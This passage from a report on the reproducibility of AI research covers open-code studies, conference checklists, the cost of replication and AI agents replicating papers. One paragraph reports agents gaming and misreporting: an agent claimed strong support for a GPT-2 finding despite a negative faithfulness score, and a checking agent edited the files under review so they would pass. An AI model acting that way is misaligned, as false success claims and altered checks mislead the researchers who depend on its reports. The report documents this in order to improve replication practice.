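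Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to reproduce 22 highly cited AI papers from 2012 to 2016, spending at most 40 hours on each. They at least partly reproduced 6 of the 7 papers that shared code and data (86%), and 5 of the 15 that shared only data (33%). The sample is small, and the 95% confidence intervals (49% to 97% and 15% to 58%) overlap.

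Missing hyperparameters hardly predicted failure in this study, but problems with the data did. Reproduction failed for only about a third of the six papers that left out some hyperparameters. It failed for all five papers whose dataset differed from the version online, and for all four that didn't explain how the data was divided into training and test sets. This doesn't show that SAE researchers can leave out settings, because a reproduction counted as a success if it led to the same conclusion, such as one method beating another. Such a conclusion can hold despite many changes that would alter an SAE's features.

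Time and expertise also affect the success rate. In an earlier study, Edward Raff reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code. Gundersen and colleagues suggest that his rate was higher than theirs partly because he worked for years on a narrow range of methods that he knew well.

Sharing code and data has become much more common. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64% over the same period, but this applies the 86% and 33% from the 22-paper study to the whole field. It also counts a link to code as shared code, whether or not the code is complete.

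It is less clear that conference rules caused the change. NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, AAAI and IJCAI in 2021 and ICML in 2023, while ICLR has invited an optional statement since 2022. Coakley and colleagues tracked seven kinds of documentation at each of the five conferences. Documentation improved faster after the new rule than before it in only 15 of the 35 cases, which is no better than chance. Hardware descriptions were the clearest exception, improving faster at all five conferences. Code and data are requested but not required in the 2023 and 2024 checklists that Gundersen and colleagues reviewed.

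In ICML's 2026 Open Reproductions challenge, AI agents tried to reproduce papers and kept logbooks. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the organisers told the AI judge not to trust the agents' own assessments, and they rechecked every claim that a paper was wrong.

Good documentation and a working environment seem to help people as well as AI agents. Momeni and colleagues watched 47 attempts to run computational social science methods that the researchers had already confirmed would run. Participants encountered fewer errors caused by the repository when it had edited documentation, and they succeeded most often when it also had a ready-made software environment. Different participants tried different repositories, so some of the gap may come from the methods they were given.

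### How well AI agents replicate papers

Salunkhe and colleagues sorted their 100 papers by what the authors had released, and the resulting groups roughly match three steps of the ladder. They then gave each paper once to each of four AI agents.

| Released by the authors | Agent's task | Papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | Run the evaluation | 34 | 41% |
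| Code and data | Train the model, then evaluate it | 33 | 27% |
| No code | Write the code from the paper | 33 | 15% |

Released materials seem to help, but each row covers different papers, and the papers without code may be harder for other reasons. The agents weren't the strongest available, so the best models of late 2026 would probably do better.

The agents rarely ran out of computing time, and failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. An agent that compared its loss or L0 with the published values along the way could catch an error before the final result.

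Agents do much better when they only have to rerun code known to work. Salunkhe and colleagues note that recent models have nearly reached the maximum score on CORE-Bench, a test of that kind. On PaperBench, where agents write the code themselves, the best agent in early 2025 scored 27% on a set of papers where people scored 41%. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) found no later results for that comparison, so the comparison is weak evidence about current agents.

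Better records help replication modestly. The structured folders that Liu and colleagues propose greatly improved agents' answers to questions about a paper, but raised their success at reproducing it only from 57.4% to 64.4%. Most of the remaining difficulty seems to be in carrying out the work rather than finding the settings.

Agents can also produce false successes. In one replication that Bai and colleagues checked, an agent wrote that its results strongly supported a well-known finding about GPT-2, although its circuit had a faithfulness score of -4.2%. The agent may have taken the published answer from its training data. In early tests, the checking agent sometimes edited the files under review so they would pass. A group using agents for replication should keep the original files read-only, hide the expected result where possible, and have someone else recompute the score from the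 saved outputs.

### Repeated mistakes, closed models and cost

An exact rerun repeats the original's mistakes. In the acronym project, rerunning the code would have given 0.66 again, because the code would again have stopped after 20 examples. The mismatch appeared only because the checking agent followed the written method. But a rerun helps in finding the cause of a mismatch. Once a researcher has reproduced the 0.66, they can switch to the full dataset, change nothing else, and see whether the number of examples explains the gap.

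Closed models limit replication more severely. Outsiders can't retrain Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet or recompute their metrics, because only the company can collect the model's activations. Gundersen and colleagues consider it almost impossible to independently reproduce some results on such models.

The company can partly remedy this by running the same method on a small open model and publishing the weights, configuration and training log. Outsiders can then carry out every replication step on that version. This tests the method but not the claim about the closed model, and some problems, such as the many dead features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE, may appear only at scale. If the company also publishes the log of the large run, outsiders can see how its loss, L0 and share of dead features changed during training, and whether the small version behaves similarly.

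Replication often costs less than it seems, because the early steps of the ladder are cheap and a smaller experiment can often support the same claim. Salunkhe and colleagues limited each of their 100 targets to 96 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, or at most $192 per target at their price of $2 an hour. They could take the computing time directly from only 20 of the papers and had to estimate it for the rest, so authors could help by stating it.

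Very large SAEs cost far more to train, and few groups could afford to retrain one with several seeds. Other groups can still recompute its metrics if the weights are public, and they can retrain a narrower version or a single layer.

Logs of failed attempts can save money too. Liu and colleagues analysed 24,008 runs by AI agents on research-engineering tasks and found that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the cost. Agents with records of earlier failures made faster progress on new tasks, but the records sometimes kept a capable agent from trying a different approach.
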